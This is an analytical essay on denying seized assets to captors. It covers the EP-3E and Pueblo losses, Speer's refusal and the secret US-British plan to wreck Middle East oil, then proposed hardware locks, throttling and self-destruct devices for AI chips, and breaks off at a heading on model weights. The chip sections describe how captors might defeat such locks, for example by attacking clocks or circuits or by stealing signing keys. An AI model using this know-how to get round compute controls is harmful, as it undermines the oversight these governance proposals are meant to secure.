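The plane landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew stayed on board for about another 26 minutes. The Intercept puts the flight at about 40 minutes, which does not match the report's own timeline. The crew could not spend the whole flight on destruction because they first put on parachutes and prepared to jump. U.S. Navy and NSA investigators still concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the plane.

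The crew kept classified material on board partly because many of them thought they were about to crash into the sea. Their squadron's plan was to let the material sink with the plane in water more than 6,000 feet deep, but to destroy it before landing in hostile territory. Osborn decided to land but did not announce it over the loudspeakers. The senior officer for intercepted communications still expected a crash at sea, so he kept the material on board. Several crew members saw others packing it into a cabinet and worried that it should be thrown out of the hatch instead, but none of them insisted. After landing, nobody told Osborn it was still there, and he left the plane believing that only scraps remained.

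The most damaging losses were two computers with software for analyzing foreign signals. The crew stowed one undamaged in the galley and threw the other on the floor. When China returned the plane in pieces, the hard drives in both were shattered. Investigators repeated in a laboratory what the crew had done to the second computer and could not damage the drive. They concluded that China had copied the data from both machines and then broken the drives itself, so the shattered drives were not evidence that the crew had succeeded.

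Some of the destruction deprived the crew of things they still needed. In their hurry, they destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists while the pilots were still trying to land a damaged plane. They also cut power to a secure satellite radio, which wiped its stored frequencies and left them out of contact until they landed. An officer happened to remember the frequency, so they could report that they had landed safely. An emergency may thus require the owner to keep using equipment that also has to be destroyed, and a crew that destroys things faster will lose more of what it needs.

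As on the Pueblo, the codes were the least compromised. The crew threw most of the keys out of the hatch, and within 15 hours the US had replaced all but one of the keys that had been on board. The Intercept reports that the remaining key, used worldwide to authenticate GPS data, took nearly two weeks to replace and that all 250,000 of its users needed notice before the change. Investigators rated the damage to US codes as low because designers of code machines assume that an enemy will eventually capture them. The makers of the eavesdropping systems had assumed that crews would destroy them in time. The investigators called for designing those systems to withstand capture too, with encryption and rapid overwriting of disks, so that protecting their secrets would not depend on crews smashing equipment with axes.

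### Staying ready for years

The Navy still had not fixed the problem 33 years after the Pueblo. Crews were supposed to train in emergency destruction, but only one of the 24 people on the EP-3E had ever taken part in an in-flight drill, and eight reported no training at all. The plane had no shredder, and its only axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for cutting a way out after a crash. Nobody opened the written destruction plan that was on board.

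The same crew's experience is fairly good evidence that training matters. They had often practiced bailing out. "We trained parachute drills about a million times," one of them told The Intercept. Their preparations to jump went largely as they should, straight after the collision and in terrible noise, but the destruction they began a few minutes later was chaotic. The comparison isn't perfect, because putting on a parachute is simpler than sorting and destroying a cabin full of secret material.

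Training lapses because it takes time and money every year, while a seizure may never come. The U.S. Navy and NSA investigators blamed "systemic complacency", which persisted even though Chinese pilots had been flying closer to American planes for months and the United States had formally complained in December 2000. They also found that the crew came from two units that trained in different countries, and that a full crew often met for the first time on its first mission.

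An owner can rely less on drills by installing the means of destruction permanently, as Switzerland did when it mined its own bridges and tunnels. This leaves less to do when the destruction is needed, but people drive over the charges in the meantime, and the owner must guard and maintain them for as long as they stay there. Charges already in place can also go off by mistake, as they did at Mülheim, where a single bomb set them off and destroyed the bridge. Switzerland has since removed its explosives.

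### Speer's refusal

On March 19, 1945, twelve days after Remagen, Hitler ordered the destruction of infrastructure throughout Germany so that the Allies could not use it. Although the order left little doubt about what he wanted, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, disobeyed it and obstructed others who might have carried it out. Much of the detail comes from Speer himself, who had an interest after the war in appearing to have resisted Hitler.

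Germany was about to lose, so the destruction could hardly have changed the outcome, and Germans would have had to live without whatever their own side blew up. People are likely to refuse in this way whenever they also rely on the asset they are supposed to destroy. They have more to gain by leaving it intact as defeat gets closer. A similar interest had led the oil companies at Palembang to persuade the Dutch army to plan only limited destruction.

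Few people now wish that Speer had been more obedient to Hitler's demolition orders. This complicates the always/never requirement, which treats any failure to act on a proper order as a fault. An official who can refuse can block a bad order as well as a good one. Removing that official makes the mechanism more reliable for whoever is in command, including someone in Hitler's position.

### The causes that recur

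Late orders contributed to most of these failures. Scheller waited for his artillery, the Pueblo's crew waited for the first shots, and the Dutch order at Palembang came in the middle of the night, when paratroopers were already at the refineries. There was a reason to wait in each case, because the asset was still useful and the threat might have passed. Ordering destruction earlier would therefore mean destroying more assets that would never have been seized, and those cases don't appear in histories of failed denial.

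More time alone would not have been enough. The EP-3E crew had time to throw out everything sensitive, but they did not know what they had on board, how to destroy it or whether they were going to land. Excess material is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, since an owner can remove it before an emergency, and doing so would have made a large difference on both the ship and the plane. Unclear authority is harder to fix. At Remagen the commander changed a few hours before the attack, and on the EP-3E three officers each knew part of the situation and did not tell the others.

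An automatic mechanism for AI chips or weights would avoid several of these causes, because it would not need axes, wait for an artillery battalion, or have to find the right officer. But its designers would have to decide in advance which signal means that a seizure is under way, and nobody on the spot could correct a bad choice. The charges at Mülheim went off without an order or trained staff and destroyed a bridge that no enemy was trying to take.

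## What did the secret Cold War plan to deny Middle East oil involve?

From 1949 the United States and Britain secretly prepared to wreck the Middle East's oil industry if the Soviet Union invaded. American and British companies ran most of the oil fields, and their employees were to carry out much of the plan. The plan is a closer precedent for AI than the wartime demolitions because governments drew it up in peacetime for privately run plants on foreign soil. The Soviet Union never invaded, so the history shows how hard it was to prepare the plan and keep it secret, but not whether it would have worked.

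President Truman approved the policy on January 10, 1949, as National Security Council paper NSC 26/2. The plan stayed secret until 1996, when Everly and Crumpley reported in *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* on a copy they had found in a university library. The US government has since declassified many related papers, and British files supplied much of the detail in Everly's *The Top-Secret Cold War Plan to Keep Soviet Hands Off Middle Eastern Oil* (2016).

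### Why wreck the refineries and plug the wells?

Officials set out the reasoning in NSC 26, a study they finished in August 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. By then the heads of the US armed services had concluded that the Allies could not expect to hold Middle Eastern oil against a determined Soviet attack, according to the National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948). The historian Ervand Abrahamian doubts that the threat was serious. He told IranWire that the Soviets had shown little interest in the region since 1921, and that Western governments wrongly believed they were running out of oil. But the planners could justify preparing even for an unlikely invasion, because they expected the preparations to cost relatively little. The preparations did turn out to be relatively inexpensive, though the planners underestimated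 the political consequences.

Planners considered two ways to deny the oil. Workers with the right materials could destroy surface facilities, such as refineries, storage tanks and loading equipment, within a few hours, which would stop the Soviets from using the oil even if the wells were open. Workers could also plug the wells with concrete, but that would take 30 to 60 days.

The main argument for plugging was that it would conserve the oil for use after the Soviets left, whereas demolition was a way to deny it. A retreating army might set open wells on fire, and the uncontrolled flow of oil and gas could drain the reserves. A plugged well would never produce again, but its owner could later drill a new one to reach the same oil.

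American officials kept changing their minds about which aim mattered more. In NSC 26/2, the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), they went ahead with plans for the surface plant but postponed a decision on plugging the wells until they had studied it further. They later added plugging to the plans. In August 1953 the State Department wanted to remove most of it, arguing that protecting the reserves was mainly in the interest of the companies and local governments.

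Four months later, government planners restored the goal of saving the oil for later Western use. The National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953), a draft of the policy that President Eisenhower approved in 1954 as NSC 5401, ranked that goal above denying the oil to the Soviets for general use. The planners thought the Soviets were unlikely to get much of it out of the region anyway, much as German planners had doubted that they could bring Caucasus oil home. The United States also needed the oil more, because its net imports had doubled since 1949, to 600,000 barrels a day.

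The Americans and the British disagreed about how much to destroy. According to the National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), the Americans wanted to destroy selected targets so that the plants would be beyond use or repair for 6 to 12 months. The owners could then restart them fairly quickly after a Soviet withdrawal. The British planned total destruction because they expected the Soviets to wreck whatever was left before leaving. If the British were right, leaving the plants repairable would have helped only the Soviets. The American timeline was at least realistic, since armies that captured damaged oil fields and refineries in the world wars had often needed about six months to get them working again.

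### The CIA and the oil companies

The State Department supervised the plan and the CIA worked out the details. The United States was responsible for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and Britain for Iran and Iraq. For Iraq, Britain intended to fly in army engineers, who would be helped by oil company volunteers with temporary commissions. The Americans relied mainly on company employees. A small force of US Marines also trained to destroy facilities in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, but the military withdrew it in early 1950.

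The plan for the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) served as the model. Aramco produced Saudi Arabia's oil and belonged to four American companies. In May 1951 George Prussing, the CIA officer in charge, told British officials that 645 Aramco employees had been assigned roles. Only 45 knew the whole plan. Five CIA agents also worked undercover at Aramco, in jobs such as storekeeper, and reported on the company's progress. Aramco's staff filled binders with photographs, diagrams and instructions, and stored about ten tons of explosives. The explosives attracted little notice because the company routinely used them.

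British companies were warier. The chairman of Anglo-Iranian Oil (later BP) pulled out of the plan in late 1950, fearing that Iran would expel the company if it found out. He relented under pressure in early 1951, but insisted on approving any order to carry out the plan until he was sure the company could recover its losses. British officials hid his cooperation from the Americans because the chairman thought an American competitor might leak it.

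Iran then nationalized Anglo-Iranian in the spring of 1951. The company had produced half the Middle East's oil, and its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Britain gave up its plans for ground demolition there because it had no troops to spare and the work would be extremely dangerous without the refinery's staff. The plan had been prepared against invasion, but it failed because expropriation, another kind of seizure, removed the people who were supposed to carry it out.

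Aramco also became more reluctant as it had more to lose. By 1952 it was producing more than twice as much oil as in 1948, according to Everly, and it employed a growing number of Saudis who might notice the preparations. That March it told the US government that it would stop planning surface demolition unless the Saudi government knew and agreed. In July it asked for the explosives to be removed. American and British officials left them in place because they decided that moving them was more likely to expose the plan.

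The oil companies said they had no right under ordinary employment contracts to order staff to blow up a refinery, and none of the four companies in the American area would accept responsibility for doing so. Officials therefore planned to ask employees to volunteer "as individuals" when the time came.

They also considered preparing letters to hand over when the plan was carried out, one requisitioning the property, another instructing the employees, and a third promising to seek the local ruler's approval. Gulf Oil wanted the words "requisitioned for destruction", which had a precedent in the wartime Philippines, while Bahrain Petroleum preferred "commandeered". The wording mattered because the companies expected compensation, and neither government had promised any.

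### How ready was the plan?

American officials preparing for talks in London in September 1952 wrote that pre-war plans for oil denial had "never before been so perfected". This was fair for the technical drawings and instructions. The table shows how far the other parts of the plans had progressed by January 1953, according to the National Security Council.

| Country | Responsible | State of the plan | Explosives |
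|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | US | Incomplete; Aramco had stopped work on it in the field | Enough for the oil fields and refinery, but none at pipeline stations |
| Bahrain | US | Complete | Not yet delivered |
| Kuwait | US | Complete | Bought, but still in the United States |
| Qatar | US | Not yet drawn up, for lack of technical staff | Bought, but not yet shipped |
| Iraq | Britain | Complete for refineries and stocks; no plugging | Troops would bring them by air |
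| Iran | Britain | Bombing only | Not applicable |

Four years after Truman's approval, Saudi Arabia was the only country in the American area with explosives in place, and the company there had stopped cooperating in the field.

Volunteers would also have had to do a difficult job quickly while an army approached. Aramco thought it could carry out the surface demolitions in 48 hours if it had the staff, and half of that time would go to briefing them. In Bahrain, 100 men who had never heard of the plan were to follow written instructions and finish in a day or two.

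Each government also wanted a say before the other gave the order. For Bahrain, the US Secretary of State would consult the British and then inform the American consul general in Dhahran, who would pass the order to Britain's senior representative in the Gulf. The British warned that in Iraq there might be no time for consultation. They allowed their engineers 24 hours to destroy everything and six hours to destroy the most important parts.

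The planners also had reason to worry about the Iraqi government. During the Second World War, the Iraq Petroleum Company delayed some demolitions until an enemy seemed about to arrive. By then the local authorities had placed guards on the installations and were watching the British staff. A host government that learns of a denial plan at the last minute may try to stop it.

By August 1953 the State Department could not assume that the Saudi plans were up to date or that enough trained technicians remained, according to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953). The State Department wanted the Defense Department to take over. The military chiefs had already replied that the existing approach was sound and needed no more involvement from Defense. The Defense Department later refused to commit troops to ground demolition because it expected a troop shortage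 in the region.

Some cooperation resumed in 1954. William Chandler, then a vice president of Tapline, the Aramco-owned company that ran a pipeline across Saudi Arabia, told Everly that Tapline supervisors trained with explosives and kept them in footlockers under their beds. It is unclear how much this improved the overall plan.

### What did the host governments know?

The United States and Britain apparently never told the host governments about the plan, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that has published many of the documents. Nobody knows for certain whether the Saudi kings found out. Parker Hart, the consul general in Dhahran from 1949 to 1951, told Everly and Crumpley that he had never informed the Saudis but suspected that someone had.

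Officials knew from the beginning that the plan was legally doubtful. In NSC 26 they acknowledged that the United States had no right in peacetime to enter a friendly country and destroy its resources without consent. They left it to the Secretary of State to decide whether to ask for consent, and specified that King Ibn Saud in particular should learn of the plan only if the Secretary chose to tell him.

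By 1952 the United States and Britain had a stronger reason to keep the denial plan secret. They were about to invite Middle Eastern countries to join them in defending the region, and the plan assumed that this defense would fail. British officials thought Arab governments would not cooperate if they learned of plans "based on the overrunning of their countries in war". The Americans also did not trust the Saudi government to keep the secret.

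Aramco and Kuwait Oil, by contrast, wanted to tell the local rulers early, because they thought a leak would do more damage than an admission. They had some evidence for this. In December 1950 a Tehran newspaper alarmed Iranian politicians by reporting rumors of a British plan to destroy Iran's oil industry in a war. An Anglo-Iranian executive told the Foreign Office that the article was "far too near the truth".

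Plugging the wells was the slowest method, but it was also the one the host governments were most likely to accept. Some US officials thought they would approve of it if asked, and the companies were confident they could explain it as a way of protecting the country's oil. Demolishing a refinery was much harder to justify, although American planners proposed in December 1953 to seek Saudi consent for that too, when the time seemed right.

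Secrecy made the plan less likely to work. The planners could not store explosives at the pipeline stations, train large teams or prepare the Iraqi wells for plugging, because local employees would have noticed. They also had to rely on a few vetted Americans and Britons.

### Radiological and nuclear options

In NSC 26/2, officials also asked for a study of "radiological measures", which meant scattering radioactive material over the oil fields so that nobody could work there. The US military began testing such weapons in Utah in October 1949. According to Everly and Crumpley, crews could not transport the material without exposing themselves to radiation, and wind spread it unevenly. The planners rejected the idea as impractical in the desert.

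The British considered nuclear weapons more seriously. They had no staff in Iran to carry out demolitions, so they had turned to bombing. They already expected an attack on Abadan to kill many people, and wanted the United States to share responsibility for it. They also remembered how hard it had been to knock out German refineries with ordinary bombs. In 1955 Britain's military chiefs endorsed a report that called nuclear bombardment the "most complete method of destroying oil installations". Early the next year, according to Everly, a British memorandum described American nuclear weapons as the only feasible means of denial in Iran in the near future.

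British officials discussed the idea with Americans in London, but the records mention no American reaction. Prussing then visited Iran and found that demolition on the ground could still work. A 1953 coup had brought in a friendlier government, and American oil companies now had staff there. Minutes of Britain's Chiefs of Staff Committee from 1956 cite the growing number of Americans as a reason to expect ground demolition instead of nuclear bombing. The British had considered the most destructive option because they lacked people inside the plants who could carry out more limited destruction.

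### The end of denial by civilians

In 1956 George Weber, a member of the National Security Council's staff, argued for ending the plan. He thought that more training made a leak more likely, and that when the Soviets retreated they would destroy whatever selective demolition had spared. The plan also dealt only with a Soviet invasion, but Arab nationalism had become another threat to Western control of the oil, and Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal that year.

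Eisenhower kept the aim of denial but changed who would carry it out. NSC 5714, the National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957), allowed only "direct military action" to deny the oil, and only when an enemy was about to seize the area. The policy now mainly emphasized protecting the facilities from sabotage and conserving the oil. Companies and local governments were to help with both, including by plugging wells. The State Department explained that covert denial by civilian agencies was no longer feasible.

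Bill Otto, who had managed Aramco's part of the plan, destroyed the ten tons of explosives in a blast that rattled windows miles away. He also removed the explosives kept under the beds at Tapline. In 1963 the Kennedy White House asked whether NSC 5714 was still US policy. Everly found no reply.

The effort had some success. Bahrain's plan was complete, the secret mostly held, and no demolition charge is known to have gone off by mistake. If the Soviets had invaded in 1953, some of the demolition might have worked. But the United States depended on companies that could withdraw, and it could not ask the host countries for help without revealing that it had planned for their defeat.

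American chips in data centers abroad raise a similar problem. A remote lock would not need hidden explosives or volunteers from the local staff, so it would avoid many of the difficulties Aramco faced, but planners would still have to decide what to tell the host government. A government that discovered a secret lock might seize the site or buy its chips elsewhere, while one that knew from the start could refuse the lock or demand a say in its use.

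## How could AI chips be made to stop working for whoever seizes them?

The leading published designs would make a chip stop working unless it keeps receiving permission from an authorizer, the body that issues usage licenses. A captor who disconnected the chip would cut off that permission and shut it down. But engineers have built only some of the parts, and the complete designs would take years to reach most data centers. Nobody knows how long they would resist attacks by a state that has the chips in its own laboratories.

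### Why not send an "off" command?

An "off" command works only if it reaches the chip, and whoever seizes the chip can block the command by disconnecting the network or shielding the chip from radio signals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that expiring licenses are the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because whoever holds a chip controls what information reaches it.

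Designers prefer a dead man's switch, which disables the chip unless it receives a valid license, because a captor can block a shutdown command much more easily than obtain a license that only the authorizer can sign.

The authorizer still has to know when to stop signing licenses. An invasion makes that obvious, but a smuggler can pose as the lawful owner and keep applying for them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that regulators inspect chips at random and stop issuing licenses for any that are missing. Stolen chips could still keep working until an inspector noticed the loss.

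A location check could fill part of this gap. The chip exchanges messages with a trusted computer at a known place, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is, since no signal can travel faster than light. According to Petrie and colleagues, this typically locates a chip only to the level of a country. A chip that locked itself outside its permitted area would be less useful to smugglers, or to raiders who carried it across a border, but the lock would not stop an occupying army from using the chips where they are.

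### How the embedded off-switch works

The most detailed design is James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, from September 2025. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block goes through the same steps independently:

1. The block generates a random one-time number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
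3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits.
4. If the license is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls.

The one-time number stops a captor from reusing a recorded license. Each number is 128 bits long, so a repeat is extremely unlikely. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block received two licenses a day for five years, the chance that the next number would match an earlier one would still be less than one in 10 trillion trillion.

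The public key can check signatures but not make them, so a captor who examined every part of the chip would find no secret they could use to forge licenses.

Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as some of the circuitry for addition or a switch that routes data. If even a few of these parts stop, the chip's results are wrong. A captor would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks, which number in the thousands on every chip, without damaging the circuits around them. This is much harder than most attacks in computer security, where the attacker needs to succeed only once.

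The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Even 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or roughly 0.5 percent of the chip's area.

Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers had added protection against attacks on the block's electronics. Larger blocks would probably still be practical, since even at four times the size they would occupy only about 2 percent of an H100. The bigger obstacles may be the effort of fitting them into a crowded chip layout and the risk that a faulty block would stop the chip for its lawful owner.

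The authorizer would also have to produce two billion signatures a day to license a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, if every block were licensed twice a day. The signing service would have to be automatic and almost always available, or it would become the main cause of outages.

### How long should a license last?

The longer a license lasts, the more computing a captor can get from a seized chip. If an army captures 100,000 chips, each with enough allowance for seven days of full use, it can get at most 700,000 chip-days of computing from them. With one day's allowance per chip, it could get at most 100,000 chip-days. But a two-day outage at the licensing service would then stop the lawful owner's chips too, while an owner who had just topped up to seven days could keep working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to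 restore a broken connection.

A captor could do more harm with 700,000 chip-days by running models than by training them. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train a system, and training usually takes months. A captor with 100,000 chips for a week would not have enough time to train a frontier model from scratch, but could run many copies of an existing one, for instance to search for weaknesses in an enemy's software.

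The allowance in Petrie's design limits how much work a chip can do, but not when the captor can do it. A chip with a trustworthy clock could have a license that expires on a fixed date, but a captor could then attack the clock too.

The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so raiders who unplug the chips and take them away get no computing, even if the owner had topped up the allowance that morning. An occupying army can use the remaining allowance only if it keeps the power on. An owner who cut the power before losing the site would reduce the captor's 700,000 chip-days to zero without destroying anything.

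However, a power cut locks out the owner as well as the captor. The chips need new licenses before they can work again, so the owner can't restart them without reaching the authorizer. If a storm cut the power for ten minutes and the network for two days, the site would be down for two days. Longer licenses would not help, because the chips lose their remaining allowance when the power fails.

Owners could prepare a backup connection, such as a satellite link, or have someone carry the one-time numbers and licenses on a storage device. The messages are small, with about 10 kilobytes of one-time numbers to send out. But even small messages could be a problem for a data center that follows the SL5 standard and has no outside connections. It would need a narrow, closely inspected channel for licenses.

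### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its license runs out. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which it would drop to 1 percent of normal performance, so a captor with 100,000 such chips would have the equivalent of 1,000. The lawful owner would still have enough computing power during an outage to diagnose the fault or keep a few essential services going.

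*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes how to slow a chip by restricting its memory. Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton University simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, running typical language-model tasks. Reducing one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80 percent. The hardware would add fewer than about 10,000 small storage circuits, and the chip would settle at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second.

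This is a mild response to seizure, since 100,000 chips running at a fifth of normal speed could still do the work of 20,000 indefinitely. Ma and Forzani were instead trying to restrain a dangerous AI model without shutting down everything else on the chip. They assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, but a captor might be able to. One trigger they suggest is a signed signal from outside, which a captor could block just as it could block an "off" command. To work against seizure, the chip would have to run slowly by default and reach full speed only with a current license.

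Petrie and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which chips without a license could still do some work, perhaps in small groups or with models the authorities had approved in advance. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a license outage. The captor could run the same models, so the authorities would have to approve only models they would not mind an enemy using. They could not reliably correct a bad choice later, because nobody can force a chip's holder to install an update to these permissions.

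### Protecting the lock itself

A captor with enough time would attack the lock. It might exploit design flaws, disturb the chip's electronics, alter its circuits, extract its secrets or try to break its cryptography. An enemy could also have sabotaged the chip during design or manufacture, years before seizing it.

Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats a state working openly on chips it holds as a harder test, and a military occupation would be such a case.

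In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. If so, a captor might unlock a few chips for study but still be unable to use the rest. Ansari is more worried about sabotage during manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. A design mistake would be similarly serious because every chip would share it. The paper therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one discovery would not defeat them all.

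The lock only has to hold until the chips are too old to be useful for frontier development. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites data from the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that this happens 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation of chips is launched. A captor who needed three years to break the lock would end up with chips that were close to obsolete for that purpose. But a captor who stole the authorizer's signing keys could unlock the chips without having to break the lock.

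Petrie and Aarne's paper belongs to a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. This proposal would protect the lock by enclosing it. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a secure enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, which would stand between the chip and the outside world. It could inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and block any work that broke its rules. One rule might require a usage license. Another might stop the chip unless its holder installed a firmware update every three months. (Firmware is the basic software that controls a device.)

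Under the proposal, the authorized parties could change the rules later. They could use the same hardware to limit the size of training runs under a treaty, check a chip's location, or lock the chip after a seizure.

In Ansari's comparison, the security blocks are redundant but spread across the chip with no single barrier to protect them. FlexHEG relies on one hardened enclosure, which is easier to strengthen but is also a single point of failure. Nvidia makes the same objection to kill switches in general. Designers could combine the approaches by placing a chip with embedded blocks inside an enclosure.

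### Showing tampering or responding to it

A tamper-responsive enclosure wipes the secret keys inside it when its sensors detect an intrusion, and its designers can also have it permanently disable the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that somebody has opened it, as a broken seal does.

According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence can be enough to check compliance with an agreement, because a country that cheats in secret wants to avoid getting caught. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard for AI hardware and compares it to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which look for signs that a country has interfered with nuclear material.

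A seal that reveals tampering would do little against an army that has taken a data center by force, because the army has no reason to hide a broken seal and inspectors probably could not get in to see it. Smugglers would not let inspectors in either. A denial mechanism therefore needs an enclosure that responds to tampering before the captor gets through it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could require such enclosures as a precaution against an "untrusted jurisdiction" seizing chips.

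The proposed design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects the owner from a hacker who wants to disable every chip at once, but it also means that the owner could not order captured chips to disable themselves. A captor who left the enclosures shut could use the chips until the license ran out. Trying to open an enclosure should disable the chip inside immediately.

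This kind of enclosure would be hard to build for AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so either heat or a coolant has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening for tools. Repairs would be difficult too, because an enclosure that technicians could open would be less secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the group can keep working after a few have failed. False alarms would also have to be rare, since each one could permanently disable a chip.

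Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small processors that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the relevant US standard, and no one had publicly broken any of them. They still expect that states can probably open today's best enclosures, but they could not estimate what this would cost for each additional chip. That cost matters because someone who seizes 100,000 chips gains little if opening each enclosure costs more than buying a chip on the black market.

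Testing won't easily settle the question. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, notes that physical defenses are much less suited to formal verification than software or a processor's logical design. Confidence in an enclosure would have to come largely from experts who had tried to break it and failed.

### Chips that destroy themselves

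Destroying a chip is more final than disabling it, because a captor might eventually unlock a disabled chip. In August 2025, a speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas reported tests of a small explosive device designed to destroy AI chips when someone tampers with them. According to the conference's page, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), licensed specialists supervised the work, and the test chip was an Nvidia P100, an early data-center model.

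Four of the eight tests listed destroyed the chip, and one dislodged it. In the other three, the chip survived or the effect was unclear. The speaker's description of the approach as suitable for immediate deployment seems premature, because the same account left combining it with advanced tamper sensors to future work. Any practical version would also have to meet requirements for permits, safe handling, transport and certified containment, according to that account.

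Nobody has shown that explosive devices would be safe in a working data center, where technicians handle the equipment every day and a false alarm could injure one of them. A tamper-responsive enclosure can wipe the keys inside it without an explosion, so the extra protection from explosives would have to be very valuable to justify these risks.

### What exists today?

Many of the components exist, but nobody has combined them into a lock that an owner could rely on. Ansari classes hardware off-switches and remote disablement as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ma and Forzani cite later work on the security-block design, a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos. Publishing code is an early step toward a chip that a manufacturer can test and sell.

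| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Compact circuits for random numbers and signature checks; published code | An AI chip with thousands of working blocks |
| Guarantee processor | Open-source security processors; network cards that could do part of the job | A version that can keep up with an AI chip's data |
| Secure enclosure | Tamper-responsive devices for small processors | One that can fit and cool an AI chip, and resist a state |
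| Throttling | A simulation | A test on a real chip |
| Self-destruction | Supervised tests on an older chip | Proof of safe, reliable use in a data center |

New hardware takes years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began active work. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, the new chips would displace older ones between 2030 and 2034.

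Petrie and Aarne also wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers companies were then planning. Their own estimate makes this look very optimistic for hardware built into the chip. They suggest companies could save time by adding parts to existing equipment, for example by replacing the network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor. But a captor may find added parts easier to separate from the chip, which makes a strong enclosure more important.

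Policy proposals have moved faster than the engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of measures for international AI agreements. Four included kill switches, and three included licensing through firmware. A government that adopted one of these plans soon would need another way to control the chips already in use.

### Could existing chips be locked?

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that licensing does not exist on current hardware, and that nobody can add it to chips whose firmware lacks the necessary features. Those chips will lack licensing for as long as they remain useful.

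Old chips, which lack locks, should become a smaller part of the problem as total computing power grows. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years, the chips in use today would provide less than 4 percent of the total. This would help only if the new chips had locks, and every year of delay adds another large batch without them. The old chips would also matter for longer if growth slowed.

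Petrie's 2024 paper proposes adding licensing to some of these chips through a firmware update, which would be quicker. Petrie thought Nvidia's H100 might be suitable because, according to the company's documents, it runs only firmware with an approved signature and can block a return to an older version. But it was unclear whether the chip also had enough secure memory to record used licenses. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

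In this version, each license is for a particular chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, a processor's basic time steps. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use up in about six to eight days.

The chip could store several licenses in advance, so this version behaves differently from the embedded off-switch after a power cut. The chip loses whatever was left on its current license but can start the next one without contacting anybody. This makes recovery easier for the owner, but it also means a captor can use any licenses that remain. To limit how many unused licenses a chip holds, a regulator could require proof that it had used its old ones before issuing more.

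The firmware version is also easier to attack. It relies on a few security components that engineers designed for other purposes, so defeating one of them could defeat the whole lock. Petrie's embedded design was meant to address this weakness. Firmware might be good enough against a smuggler without expensive equipment, but it would be unreliable against a state that could study the chips for months.

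The update would also have to be on the chip before a seizure. The manufacturer would need to write and sign it, and owners would need to install something that could stop their own equipment. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them if the law allowed it, or make the update a condition of easier export approval for future chips. Companies could also make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work best on large companies that expect to keep buying from Nvidia, and worst on the buyers most likely to pass chips on to someone else.

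## Can model weights be destroyed before a captor gets them?

An owner can make stored model weights unreadable in a fraction of a second by destroying the key that decrypts them. This works only if the owner encrypted the weights from the beginning and no other copy of the key survives. Even then, the chips running the model hold an unencrypted copy, and a captor may still find a backup elsewhere.

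### Where are the weights?

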